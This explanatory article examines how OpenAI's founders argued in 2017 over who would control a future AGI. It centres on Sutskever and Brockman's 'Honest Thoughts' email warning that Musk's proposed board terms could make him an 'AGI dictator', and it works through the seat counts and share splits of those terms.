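# The fear of an "AGI dictatorship" at OpenAI and the principle that no one person should control AGI

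## Why did OpenAI's founders have to decide who would control AGI?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a charity in December 2015, and in the summer and autumn of 2017 they negotiated over creating a for-profit company to raise money for the computers they needed. The talks broke down over control. On 20 September 2017, two of the founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Elon Musk and Sam Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", warning that the planned company could let Musk become a dictator over artificial general intelligence (AGI). The email became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

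Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. When the founders introduced their charity, they contrasted the "impressive but narrow" systems of the day with future ones that would reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task" (OpenAI, 2015).

Owning an AGI would bring unusual power because a firm could run many copies at once and put them to almost any work that people do at a desk, from writing software to planning a military campaign. That work includes AI research, so the firm could use the system to build a better one while its rivals still relied on human researchers, and its lead would grow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to the court in Musk's case. He said the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and an increasing lead over everyone else, SecurityWeek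 reported. The argument depends on the leader improving faster than rivals can copy it, which nobody could show in 2015 or 2017.

The founders still took the possibility seriously and thought it might be close. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment with the right algorithm might produce AGI, and that finding the algorithm would take perhaps two to four years more. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He also wanted the organisation to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a new kind of chip. OpenAI was therefore seeking the kind of lead that its founders feared others might gain.

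### The people in the negotiation

Musk and Altman were co-chairs of OpenAI. Musk, who also ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, was its main funder and donated at least $38 million, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Altman also ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in young technology companies. Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher whom Musk had helped recruit from Google, was research director. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, held the same post at OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman ran the work from day to day.

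Shivon Zilis was the liaison between Musk and OpenAI. She relayed proposals and wrote up what each side told her, so much of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from her notes and text messages. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, she now has four children with Musk, which is relevant when weighing her account.

### The fear of Google DeepMind

A sixth person, Demis Hassabis, mattered a great deal without taking part. He co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and remained its chief executive until August 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis persuaded Musk that AI was one of the threats to humanity. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind to watch what it was doing, and a few weeks after talking with Hassabis he described the company to Google's co-founder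 Larry Page, according to Magzter's *THE CONTROL KEY*. When Google moved to buy DeepMind, Musk tried to stop the sale, arguing that Page should not control the future of AI, according to Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023).

He failed, and the worry led to a plan for a rival. Musk testified in 2026 that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI exists because of that quarrel. He told the court that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and his answer was "An open-source nonprofit", as quoted in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk gave this account eleven years later, in a lawsuit that centred on OpenAI's charitable origins, so he had reason to emphasise the nonprofit. Emails from the time support the part about Google. On 25 May 2015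 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

Musk's best-known complaint dates from February 2016, two months after the launch. Brockman had asked him how much OpenAI should pay new researchers. Musk told him to offer more, and went on:

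> Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress.

He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Musk did not say in that message where Hassabis or his colleagues had expressed such a philosophy, and the phrase is Musk's own. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. Rivalry also influenced the founders' view. DeepMind was competing with them for the same few dozen researchers, and on the day of OpenAI's launch Altman had told Musk that he expected DeepMind to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone they had hired. But the case against concentrating control of AGI did not depend on Hassabis having bad intentions. Google had far more computing power than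 OpenAI and employed many of the best people. If AGI could give its first owner a lasting lead, it was reasonable to ask what would restrain that owner.

The fear persisted into February 2018, when Zilis wrote to Musk that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and urged Musk to try. Musk doubted that he could do so "in a meaningful way", according to court documents quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. In these exchanges the possible dictator was always somebody at a competing company, but Sutskever and Brockman's email of September 2017 applied the same worry to a fellow founder.

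### What the founders wrote about concentrated power in 2015

The founders had that worry before the negotiation. On 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs for the public announcement. He wrote that OpenAI would spread AI technology as widely as possible so that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". Altman sent back a revision about an hour later, writing more bluntly that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

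Neither phrase made it into the published text. In the announcement of 11 December, OpenAI instead wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. At first this sentence included the qualification "as is possible safely", which appears in the press release reproduced in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, and in a quotation a day later in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). By 13 December SiliconANGLE (2015) was quoting the sentence without "safely", as it appears on OpenAI's website today.

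In January 2016, someone whose name is withheld in the court papers sent Musk a blog post arguing that open publication could make AI more dangerous, because it would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. Sutskever largely agreed. He replied that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup".

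If OpenAI had given everything away, it would hardly have mattered who ran it, since anyone could have built on the work. In answers he prepared for *Wired* magazine in March 2016, Brockman still hoped that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". Once the founders allowed for secrecy, though, someone inside OpenAI would have to decide what to release, to whom and when. That person would have more power as the gap between OpenAI's private knowledge and everyone else's grew.

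Musk made the plainest early statement against one-person control in April 2016, in a comment intended for a *New York Times* columnist. He wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Altman gave a similar account under oath in 2026. He testified that the founders had not thought that AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". Altman was trying to win a court case when he said this, but the emails from 2015 and 2016 support his general point.

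They are less clear about how many people would be enough. On 24 June 2015, before OpenAI had a name, Altman sent Musk a plan for governing the future laboratory. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would receive a salary and a stake in YC's startups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman wrote that whoever ran the team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk replied "Agree on all" the same day.

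The plan had safeguards. None of the five could act alone, and because the manager was separate from the board, the person building AGI would answer to other people about its use. Altman also described the aim as "individual empowerment", a future in which many people could use the technology. Yet the five were all wealthy men from the American technology industry, two of them had chosen the group in private, and the email included no procedure for replacing them or for outsiders to object. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "the hands of the few", which Altman would write less than six months later.

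The founders had put forward several standards without choosing between them. A ban on control by "the few" would rule out the panel of five. Musk's ban on control by "any one company or person" would rule out OpenAI itself as the sole owner of AGI. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman pressed the least demanding standard, that no one person should have absolute control of AGI, whatever that person's intentions. A panel of five could satisfy that rule.

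### From a charity to a company

In 2015 OpenAI's founders could put off deciding who would control AGI, because the founders of a charity don't have to make most of the decisions about control that the founders of a company do.

Shareholders own an ordinary company. Each share usually carries a vote, and shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive hires the staff, spends the money and decides day to day what the company builds. Anyone with more than half of the votes can therefore normally choose the board, and through it choose the chief executive or take the job themselves.

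Founders can change this arrangement by agreement. They can give some shares extra votes, reserve board seats for particular investors, or require nearly all the directors to consent before anyone joins or leaves the board. Someone with 30% of the shares can then control the board if they have the right to name three of its five directors, while someone with 60% may be unable to control it if most of the seats are reserved for others. The chief executive also has influence, because directors meet only occasionally and learn much of what they know from the chief executive, who has the daily loyalty of the staff. Whether someone controls a company therefore depends on their shares, their rights over board seats and whether they are chief executive.

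A nonprofit has no shares or owners. It can earn money, but it must spend it on its stated purpose and cannot pay out profits. Its board is the highest authority, and in many nonprofits the sitting directors choose the new ones. Altman proposed such a structure in November 2015. He, Musk and Sutskever would form the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote, and the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Donating to a nonprofit does not buy votes, so Musk's millions gave him influence chiefly because he could stop giving. He had doubts about the nonprofit form from the start, and replied to Altman's proposal that a standard company with a nonprofit beside it would "probably" be better.

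The founders returned to the subject in 2017, when experiments convinced them that progress depended on very large clusters of processors. In July, Sutskever asked to go from 600 processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost up to $10 billion in total. Donors had pledged $1 billion in 2015, but investors who expected a return could supply far more, so that summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that the next step should be a for-profit company, according to the emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Brockman's outline listed a "government project" after the company, with question marks in place of a date.

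They discussed using a public benefit corporation, which they called a "B-corp". This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, so they can legally reject a profitable plan that would harm that purpose. But as in other companies with shareholders, a majority shareholder can normally elect the board.

The founders had so far discussed control of AGI as an ideal. Now they had to agree how many shares each would hold, who would appoint the directors and for how long, and who would be chief executive, a job both Musk and Altman wanted.

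## What did Sutskever and Brockman write, and what principle does it state?

Sutskever and Brockman had stated their limit on control of AGI more than three weeks before they sent "Honest Thoughts". On the last weekend of August 2017, Brockman asked Zilis to talk through the terms of the planned company, and Sutskever joined them. Zilis summarized the conversation as seven unanswered questions and emailed them to Musk at 12:01 a.m. on 28 August. She told him she was only passing on what she had heard and wasn't advocating any of it.

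### What the two would accept in August

Most of the questions were the usual ones for a new company, such as how many hours Musk would work, how the founders would divide the shares and how much money they should raise. But under the question of how long Musk's control would last, Zilis recorded one "non-negotiable", which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* as an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". This meant a guarantee that, whatever happened to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman, several people would share power over the company after an initial two or three years.

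Sutskever and Brockman would accept Musk having a great deal of control during the initial period. Zilis thought it would satisfy them if he worked five to ten hours a week and had "near full control", or worked less and had less control. They linked control to hours because they feared that someone who was rarely present would not know enough to decide well. They also wondered whether there could be some way to overrule Musk if "literally everyone else disagreed", counting a broader board as well as the other three founders. On that basis, a person has absolute control if they can decide for the company when everyone else with a say disagrees. The two only hoped for the override, but they required that power be shared after two or three years.

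Zilis did not record why they would tolerate near-full control for that long, but Sutskever's July forecast may explain it. He put the first real chance of AGI at least four years away. An initial period that began in late 2017 would end by 2020, so Musk would have run the startup and then lost sole control before AGI existed. The plan would fail if AGI came early or if Musk kept control past the date, and an "ironclad" agreement could prevent only the second.

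Musk answered seven minutes after Zilis wrote. He called the notes "very annoying", asked her to encourage the two to go and start a company, and said he'd had enough.

Zilis worded the condition, and she was reporting a conversation she described as a "random walk". But she had little reason to invent a demand that Musk would dislike, and Brockman's later testimony is consistent with her account. He told the court in 2026 that he and Sutskever met with Musk, objected to giving him what they believed would be a "dictatorship" over the future of AI, and proposed shared control. Musk thought for several minutes, refused, said he would stop funding the nonprofit until they quit, and left the room. That night Zilis phoned them "to say it's not over", according to WIRED.

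### The email of 20 September

The talks resumed and came close to a deal. On 13 September Musk sent Sutskever and Brockman a plan for the board that would give him control at first. He wrote that he would soon lose that control, and that he had "a really good feeling about this". On 19 September the two were considering their final commitment, which involved a non-solicit agreement (normally a promise not to recruit a company's staff after leaving it), but they then decided that they had made a mistake.

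Sutskever sent their email to Musk and Altman at 2:08 the next afternoon and copied Brockman, Zilis and Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller. Both men signed it, but phrases such as "Greg and I" show that Sutskever drafted it.

Musk's lawyers cited the exchange as an exhibit in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court papers. OpenAI published its own copy in December 2024, a month after the complaint. The passages about control are the same in both copies, but there are small differences elsewhere. The court's copy has "given the non-solicit agreement" where OpenAI's has "(even the non-solicit agreement)", and OpenAI's copy gives the time of all three replies as 2:17 PM, while the court's shows them arriving over nineteen hours. The exchange became public again on 30 April 2026 as trial exhibits 157 and 158, which Field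 describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

Each side has quoted the parts that help it. Musk's lawyers quoted his angry reply but described what had provoked it only as "some back and forth". OpenAI's commentary quoted the warnings to Musk but not the doubts about Altman, which readers had to find in the full email.

#### What they told Musk

Sutskever and Brockman began by telling Musk how much they wanted to work with him. They were willing to give up their shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to do so. But they said they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world", because planning seriously for success had seemed hubristic.

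Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the planned structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had shown them during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They were concerned that when the company made real progress, he would choose to keep control, even though he intended at the time to give it up.

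As evidence, they cited Musk's statements that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title at the new company so that everyone would know he was in charge. This is thin evidence on its own, because a founder who is supplying much of the money may want staff and investors to know who makes the decisions without wishing to rule over AGI. Still, Musk was ready to take a job he disliked to be seen as the person in charge, and it was reasonable to wonder how easily he would give that up.

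Altman later told the jury that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If so, Musk refused a commitment that Sutskever and Brockman had called non-negotiable in August. Altman also recalled that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it to his children. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives a similar account of the succession discussion, and adds that Musk said he needed full control because he had been "burned" by not having it in the past. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

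All of these witnesses opposed Musk in his lawsuit or in the earlier negotiation, and the remark about his children sounds like an improvised answer. It is still relevant because control that can be inherited has no end date, and an heir may not share the intentions of a trusted founder.

Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their safeguard was their ability to leave, which he called their greatest power. This was a fair point in 2017, because OpenAI had few assets beyond its researchers and Musk could hardly have built AGI without them. Sutskever and Brockman replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". By then it would own the computers and the research, and others could finish the work. A threat to leave would therefore lose force as the company approached AGI, when there was most to fear. A non-solicit agreement would have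 weakened the threat further by barring anyone who left from recruiting their old colleagues.

Last came an example that Musk could not easily dismiss:

> You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we.

"Demis" is Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In November 2015 Musk had suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field. Sutskever and Brockman now applied the same concern to Musk. They wrote that it was a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...", especially when they could design one that avoided the possibility.

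This was an appeal to consistency. Musk thought there was a serious danger that Hassabis would become a dictator, even without proof that Hassabis meant to. Musk could answer that he trusted himself more than Hassabis, but Hassabis could have said the same about him. The comparison was generous to Musk in one respect, because Google owned Hassabis's laboratory and could overrule him, while Sutskever and Brockman feared that nobody would be able to overrule Musk.

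They also raised two smaller concerns. The first was about Cerebras, an AI chip startup that OpenAI was considering buying. Sutskever expected the purchase to go through Tesla, and he objected that Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholder returns, which was not OpenAI's mission. The second was about Altman. They wrote that the nonprofit had succeeded because both Musk and Altman were in it, and Altman had acted as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They admitted that they were much worse at counterbalancing Musk themselves.

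#### What they told Altman

Sutskever and Brockman begin the part addressed to Altman by praising him, writing that whenever they were stuck, he had found an answer that "turned out to be deep and correct". They say that they understood the technical work, while he had thought hard about how structural decisions would play out over months and years.

They then told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgements during the negotiation, "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that training is designed to minimize. They meant that they could not work out what he was trying to achieve. They didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, how it connected to his political goals, and how his thinking had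 changed over time. They did not say what they thought those political goals were.

Musk and Altman both wanted the same title. Sutskever and Brockman were alarmed by Musk's reason for wanting it and did not know Altman's. They did not warn Altman that he might become a dictator, which makes sense because the proposed structure favoured Musk. But a structure is supposed to deal with doubts like the ones they had about Altman. If colleagues who work with a person every day can't tell what he wants, they have good reason to limit what he can do alone.

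#### What they admitted about themselves

Sutskever and Brockman then listed their own failings. They had let the idea of a financial return two or three years ahead drive their decisions. They explained that they had not pressed the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They also admitted that they had not spoken their "full truth", and asked all four founders to meet that day.

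This confession is hard to reconcile with Zilis's notes. In August, Sutskever and Brockman had called a limit on one-person control non-negotiable. By 19 September they were ready to commit to a structure that, by their own account the next day, could make Musk a dictator. They may have believed for a while that Musk's promise to give up control quickly would satisfy their condition, but their own explanation is that they stood to become rich and stopped asking. OpenAI later acknowledged that the founders "came close to accepting" Musk's terms.

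Sutskever and Brockman credited Altman with holding out, writing that they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug while Sam stood his ground". He had therefore defended their principle better than they had, though they could not understand his motives.

Altman wanted the job that Musk was claiming, so he could have had bad reasons as well as good ones for resisting him. Altman testified that he was "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's insistence on complete control and that he wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever over the division of shares, Bloomberg reported. Brockman and Sutskever could benefit from his resistance whichever motive was strongest.

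Sutskever and Brockman's safeguard was fragile. They had objected to relying on Musk's good intentions, but the only working check they could point to was Altman's personality. Altman could balance Musk only while both of them stayed and neither could dismiss the other. If one left, the other would have no counterbalance, and Sutskever and Brockman had just said that they were poor at providing one. Their offer to make themselves easy to fire would have made them worse at it.

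### The replies

Musk replied nine minutes later. "This is the final straw," he wrote. He told Sutskever and Brockman that they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool paying for them to create a startup. "Discussions are over," he wrote. At 3:08 PM he added that he was not giving them an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, because those were no longer on offer.

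Musk did not answer the argument about control in either message. He treated the email as a question of loyalty and suspected that Sutskever and Brockman would leave and take what he had paid for. Their offer to give up their shares counts against that suspicion, although they had also told him, when an agreement was close, that he could not have the control he wanted.

Musk was already withholding some money when he made his threat about funding. In August his money manager, Jared Birchall, had told him that he was holding back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk had told Birchall to continue, according to Field. Brockman testified that he never gave the firm commitment and that Musk never resumed the quarterly payments (Lopatto, 2026), though Musk kept paying rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020.

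OpenAI has since described what the commitment would have involved. It says Zilis told Sutskever and Brockman in early October that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. If that is accurate, Musk was asking for more votes and for terms that would have limited their freedom to leave, which he had called their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman considered the proposal but never agreed to it.

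Altman waited until 9:17 the next morning and sent one line:

> i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!

He did not explain in writing why he wanted to be chief executive, or mention his political goals. His answer did remove the immediate problem, because an organisation without shares cannot have a majority shareholder. In the *First Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers called this reassurance a lie, arguing that Altman was soon looking for ways to bring in investors.

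Zilis reported to Musk twice on 22 September. In the morning she wrote that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. In the evening, after speaking to Altman, she wrote that he too was happy to keep the nonprofit, but that he "lost a lot of trust with Greg and Ilya through this process". The rest of the note shows that Altman had lost trust in them, although the phrase alone could mean the reverse. He had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and had told them he would step away for ten days to work out how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reads the note the same way.

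Altman was also bothered that Sutskever and Brockman had kept the whole staff informed during the negotiation, which he felt had distracted people from their work. Within two days of the email in which the two had asked everyone to tell the truth, Musk had ended the talks and Altman was reconsidering whether to work with them.

### The principle

The 2017 principle is that no one person should have absolute control of AGI, whatever that person intends. Sutskever and Brockman never worded it exactly this way. The rule against absolute control by one person comes from Zilis's notes, and the reason for disregarding intentions comes from the email.

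In the email, Sutskever and Brockman accept that Musk did not plan to keep control, but they object that the structure would let him keep it if he changed his mind. They could therefore oppose his terms without calling him a bad man or a poor leader. On New Year's Day 2018, just over three months later, Sutskever wrote to Musk that he was the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world", as quoted by Field. Sutskever had reason to flatter him because OpenAI still needed money, but the compliment contradicts nothing in the September email.

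When Brockman testified in 2026, he objected to one person controlling AGI, and according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, he also argued that Musk was the wrong man for the job. The founders could have met the objection to Musk by finding someone better, but the objection in the email would apply to that person too.

The principle matters most if the company succeeds. Absolute control of the new company would have meant little if it had failed, but might have given Musk power over everyone else if it had built AGI. Founders must settle the rules early, when success seems remote and money more pressing. By the time the danger is obvious, the person in control has the most to lose by accepting a limit, and no one else can impose one. This is why Sutskever and Brockman blamed themselves for thinking only two or three years ahead.

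The principle allows one person to lead. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever would have accepted Musk as chief executive with a majority stake, but could not "hand him unilateral total control over the AGI". This large concession was safe only if other rules, such as limits on how many directors Musk could appoint, prevented his shares from giving him the final say. The August terms allowed him even more control for the first two or three years, as long as that control was certain to end.

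OpenAI has since stated the rule more strictly. It said online that it could not agree terms with Musk because it was against the mission "for any individual to have absolute control over OpenAI", as quoted by Michigan Public (2026). This version is about control of the company instead of AGI, and it makes no exception for an initial period. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman were willing to give one man near-full control of the company for a time, and they were still only asking about an override in extreme cases.

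The September email is also a little softer than the August notes, which treated the limit as non-negotiable. In the email, Sutskever and Brockman called a structure that could produce a dictator a bad idea, "especially given that we can create some other structure". Part of their case therefore depended on a workable alternative, which they didn't describe. The notes say only that power should be "distributed", not among how many people, who would choose them or who could remove them.

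The principle rules out control by one person, but not by a small group or one company. It would be violated if Musk could decide alone against everyone else, but four founders with equal votes would satisfy it, even if they shut out the rest of the world and three of them always voted together. In October 2015 Altman had proposed something similar, a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members, and up to three more people might join within a year, according to Field. Such a board could stop one person from acting alone while still leaving the decision to a handful of people.

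A single company could also own the only AGI and still satisfy the principle if its directors could overrule its leader. Musk's standard of April 2016 would have ruled that out. "Honest Thoughts" comes near this problem only in its complaint about buying Cerebras through Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman worried there that a company might serve its shareholders at the expense of OpenAI's mission, which could happen no matter how many people controlled the company.

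An AGI dictatorship would mainly endanger people outside the company, and a united board might threaten them as much as one man would. Sutskever and Brockman addressed the case they faced, in which nobody inside the company could refuse one person. All the founders could endorse a limit on such control in general terms. SecurityWeek reported that in the lawsuit each side accused the other of seeking one-person control of AGI. They could agree on the principle and still fight over it because it does not specify how many shares, board seats or years in charge amount to absolute control.

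## Would Musk's terms have let him rule alone?

The founders never signed the terms that alarmed Sutskever and Brockman, but rough versions survive. On 4 September 2017 Brockman and Zilis discussed Musk's proposal by text message, and on 13 September Musk set out his plan for the board in an email. The texts and the email both give numbers of seats, which is enough to work out who could have outvoted whom. The terms may have changed again in the week before "Honest Thoughts".

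### From three seats to four

On 4 September Brockman was "slightly confused" about how shares and board control fitted together. As he understood it, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger, and "all the power rests with the board". Zilis said that was right. She thought the board would grow to at least seven "pretty quick", but she didn't know whether or when it would become a traditional board. She also guessed that Musk intended to include the override that Brockman and Sutskever had asked about in August.

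OpenAI attributes the messages this way. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reverses the speakers, but one reply mentions "your overrule provision", which makes sense only if Zilis was writing to Brockman.

Under this formula Musk would have had a majority on a board of five, half the votes on a board of six, and a minority on any larger board. Sutskever then suggested a board of six, with three seats for Musk and one each for Altman, Brockman and himself, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk and the other three could have blocked each other on such a board.

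Musk replied on 13 September that he should be able to appoint "four (not three) seats". The fourth seat would have given his appointees a four-to-three majority instead of a tie. He acknowledged that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

Musk expected control to change because the board would grow. Each new lead investor or ally would probably bring a director, and the founders would add some independent ones. He was aiming for twelve directors, or about sixteen if the board "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". The table shows what his four appointees could have done at each size, assuming that ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, every director voted, and the newcomers did not side with Musk.

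| Directors | Musk's share of the votes | What his four appointees could do in an ordinary vote | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | Decide alone | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | Block, but not decide | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | Neither, without help | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | Neither, without help | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | Neither, without help | 15 |

The table also assumes that the four would vote together. Directors have legal duties to the company and can defy whoever chose them, though Musk could presumably have replaced any who did.

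Press reports of the trial give different board sizes for the same plan. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk would have appointed four of twelve directors, a minority. Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) reports that Musk testified he initially sought four of seven seats.

### The rule for adding directors

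Musk would have appointed four of the seven directors, so he would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth joined who was not on his side. But he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, which meant any two could refuse a candidate. If two of Musk's appointees had voted against every candidate, he would have kept his majority indefinitely. He could also have let one newcomer in and then refused the rest, which would have left him with half the votes and the power to block any decision.

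This is an inference from a rough sketch. Musk never said he would use the rule this way, and there are innocent reasons for wanting a rule close to unanimity, such as keeping unsuitable people off an important board. He also wrote that he was "super tired" and didn't want to overcomplicate things, and he asked whether the terms seemed reasonable. A lawyer drafting the final agreement might have noticed the problem and fixed it.

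Any two of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could also have used the rule to stop Musk from filling the board with his friends. He proposed the same threshold for removing directors, so if it covered the founders' own seats, he could not have used his majority to remove the other three.

But a deadlock would have favored Musk. If the two sides had rejected each other's candidates, the board would have stayed at seven, with Musk ahead four votes to three. The others could have stopped him from enlarging his majority, but they could not have ended it.

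The best reason to think the board would have grown anyway is that OpenAI needed money. Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost up to $10 billion, and investors who put in large sums usually want a say. If Musk had refused them board seats, he might have had to find the money himself. That pressure would have been strongest in the early years, when the company needed cash and had little to show investors. A company close to AGI could have raised money on almost any terms, so Musk would have been freest to refuse new directors when his control mattered most.

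### Majority ownership and the chief executive's job

On 4 September, Brockman asked what a given percentage of the shares would be worth if the board held all the power. Zilis replied that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. According to DW, Altman testified that an early figure was 90%, and that Musk's demand later softened but "always was a majority".

Sutskever and Brockman were prepared to give him that majority. In September they proposed a division of shares that gave Musk 51.20% and the other three founders 11.01% each, with the rest going to employees, according to The Verge. Brockman confirmed the proposal in court, Local News Matters reported. He and Sutskever evidently thought Musk could own most of the company without controlling it.

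This was reasonable if the board rules were secure. Musk's 51.20% stake would also have fallen below half quickly once the company sold stock, because selling others new shares equal to about 2.4% of the existing total would have been enough. But his right to appoint four directors did not depend on owning more than half of the company, so he could have lost his majority and still controlled the board.

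His shares would have mattered more if he had wanted to change the company's charter. Musk's money manager registered the planned company in Delaware on 15 September, as OpenAI (2025) noted in its counterclaims against him. Under Delaware law, the board and shareholders with a majority of the votes must generally both approve a charter amendment. With seven directors and 51.20% of the shares, Musk could have secured both approvals. The founders could have protected themselves by requiring a separate vote of the common shareholders, who were to elect the other three directors, but Musk's email didn't mention one.

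Musk also told them that he would need to be chief executive, according to OpenAI. The other directors would not have had the votes to dismiss him until the board grew to nine members. Even then, all five of them, his three co-founders and the two newcomers, would have had to agree in order to outvote his four.

*Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* reports that Musk recalled in court talk of him and Altman being co-chairs, but said "I don't recall" about who would be chief executive. The email of 20 September, which discusses his reasons for wanting the chief executive title, is better evidence than his memory nine years later.

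### Musk's defence of his terms

Musk told the jury that if he was "providing almost all the money" for a for-profit company, "it seems like initial control would make sense". He said he would have lost control over time as more investors joined. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reported that he rejected the idea that he had wanted total control indefinitely. He also said he needed to make sure the company went in the right direction.

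He had held this last view from the beginning. When Altman asked him for money in October 2015, Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". The worry is fair, because a donor who supplies most of the money but has few votes may end up paying for work he thinks is dangerous.

Musk's email of 13 September is stronger evidence for him than his testimony, because he wrote it before the lawsuit. He said that at sixteen directors he would have 25% influence, which was his "min comfort level". The four founders' side would then have seven of the sixteen votes, and Musk accepted that if everyone else they had asked to join was "truly against us, we should probably lose". He would have had little reason to write that if he planned to rule alone forever. This arrangement is also close to the override that Sutskever and Brockman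 had wanted in August, but it would only have worked after two more directors had joined, and Musk could have kept them out.

Musk added that he didn't expect any of this to matter, because the directors would be sensible and one vote almost never decides the outcome. But if single votes rarely mattered, he could have accepted Sutskever's offer of three seats and avoided the argument.

At the trial Musk compared the plan to Tesla, where he started with a majority stake and now owns around 15%, according to Ortutay. The comparison shows that founders lose their majorities as companies grow. It is less reassuring about control, since he was still Tesla's chief executive when he testified. At OpenAI he would also have had four guaranteed board seats, and selling shares to new investors would not have reduced that number.

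### Would he have given up control?

A four-to-three majority would not by itself have given Musk more control than Sutskever and Brockman had been willing to accept. In August they had said they could live with him having near-full control for two or three years, if it was certain to end. Musk wrote in his email that his control would change "quickly", but he gave no date and named no event that would end it without his agreement.

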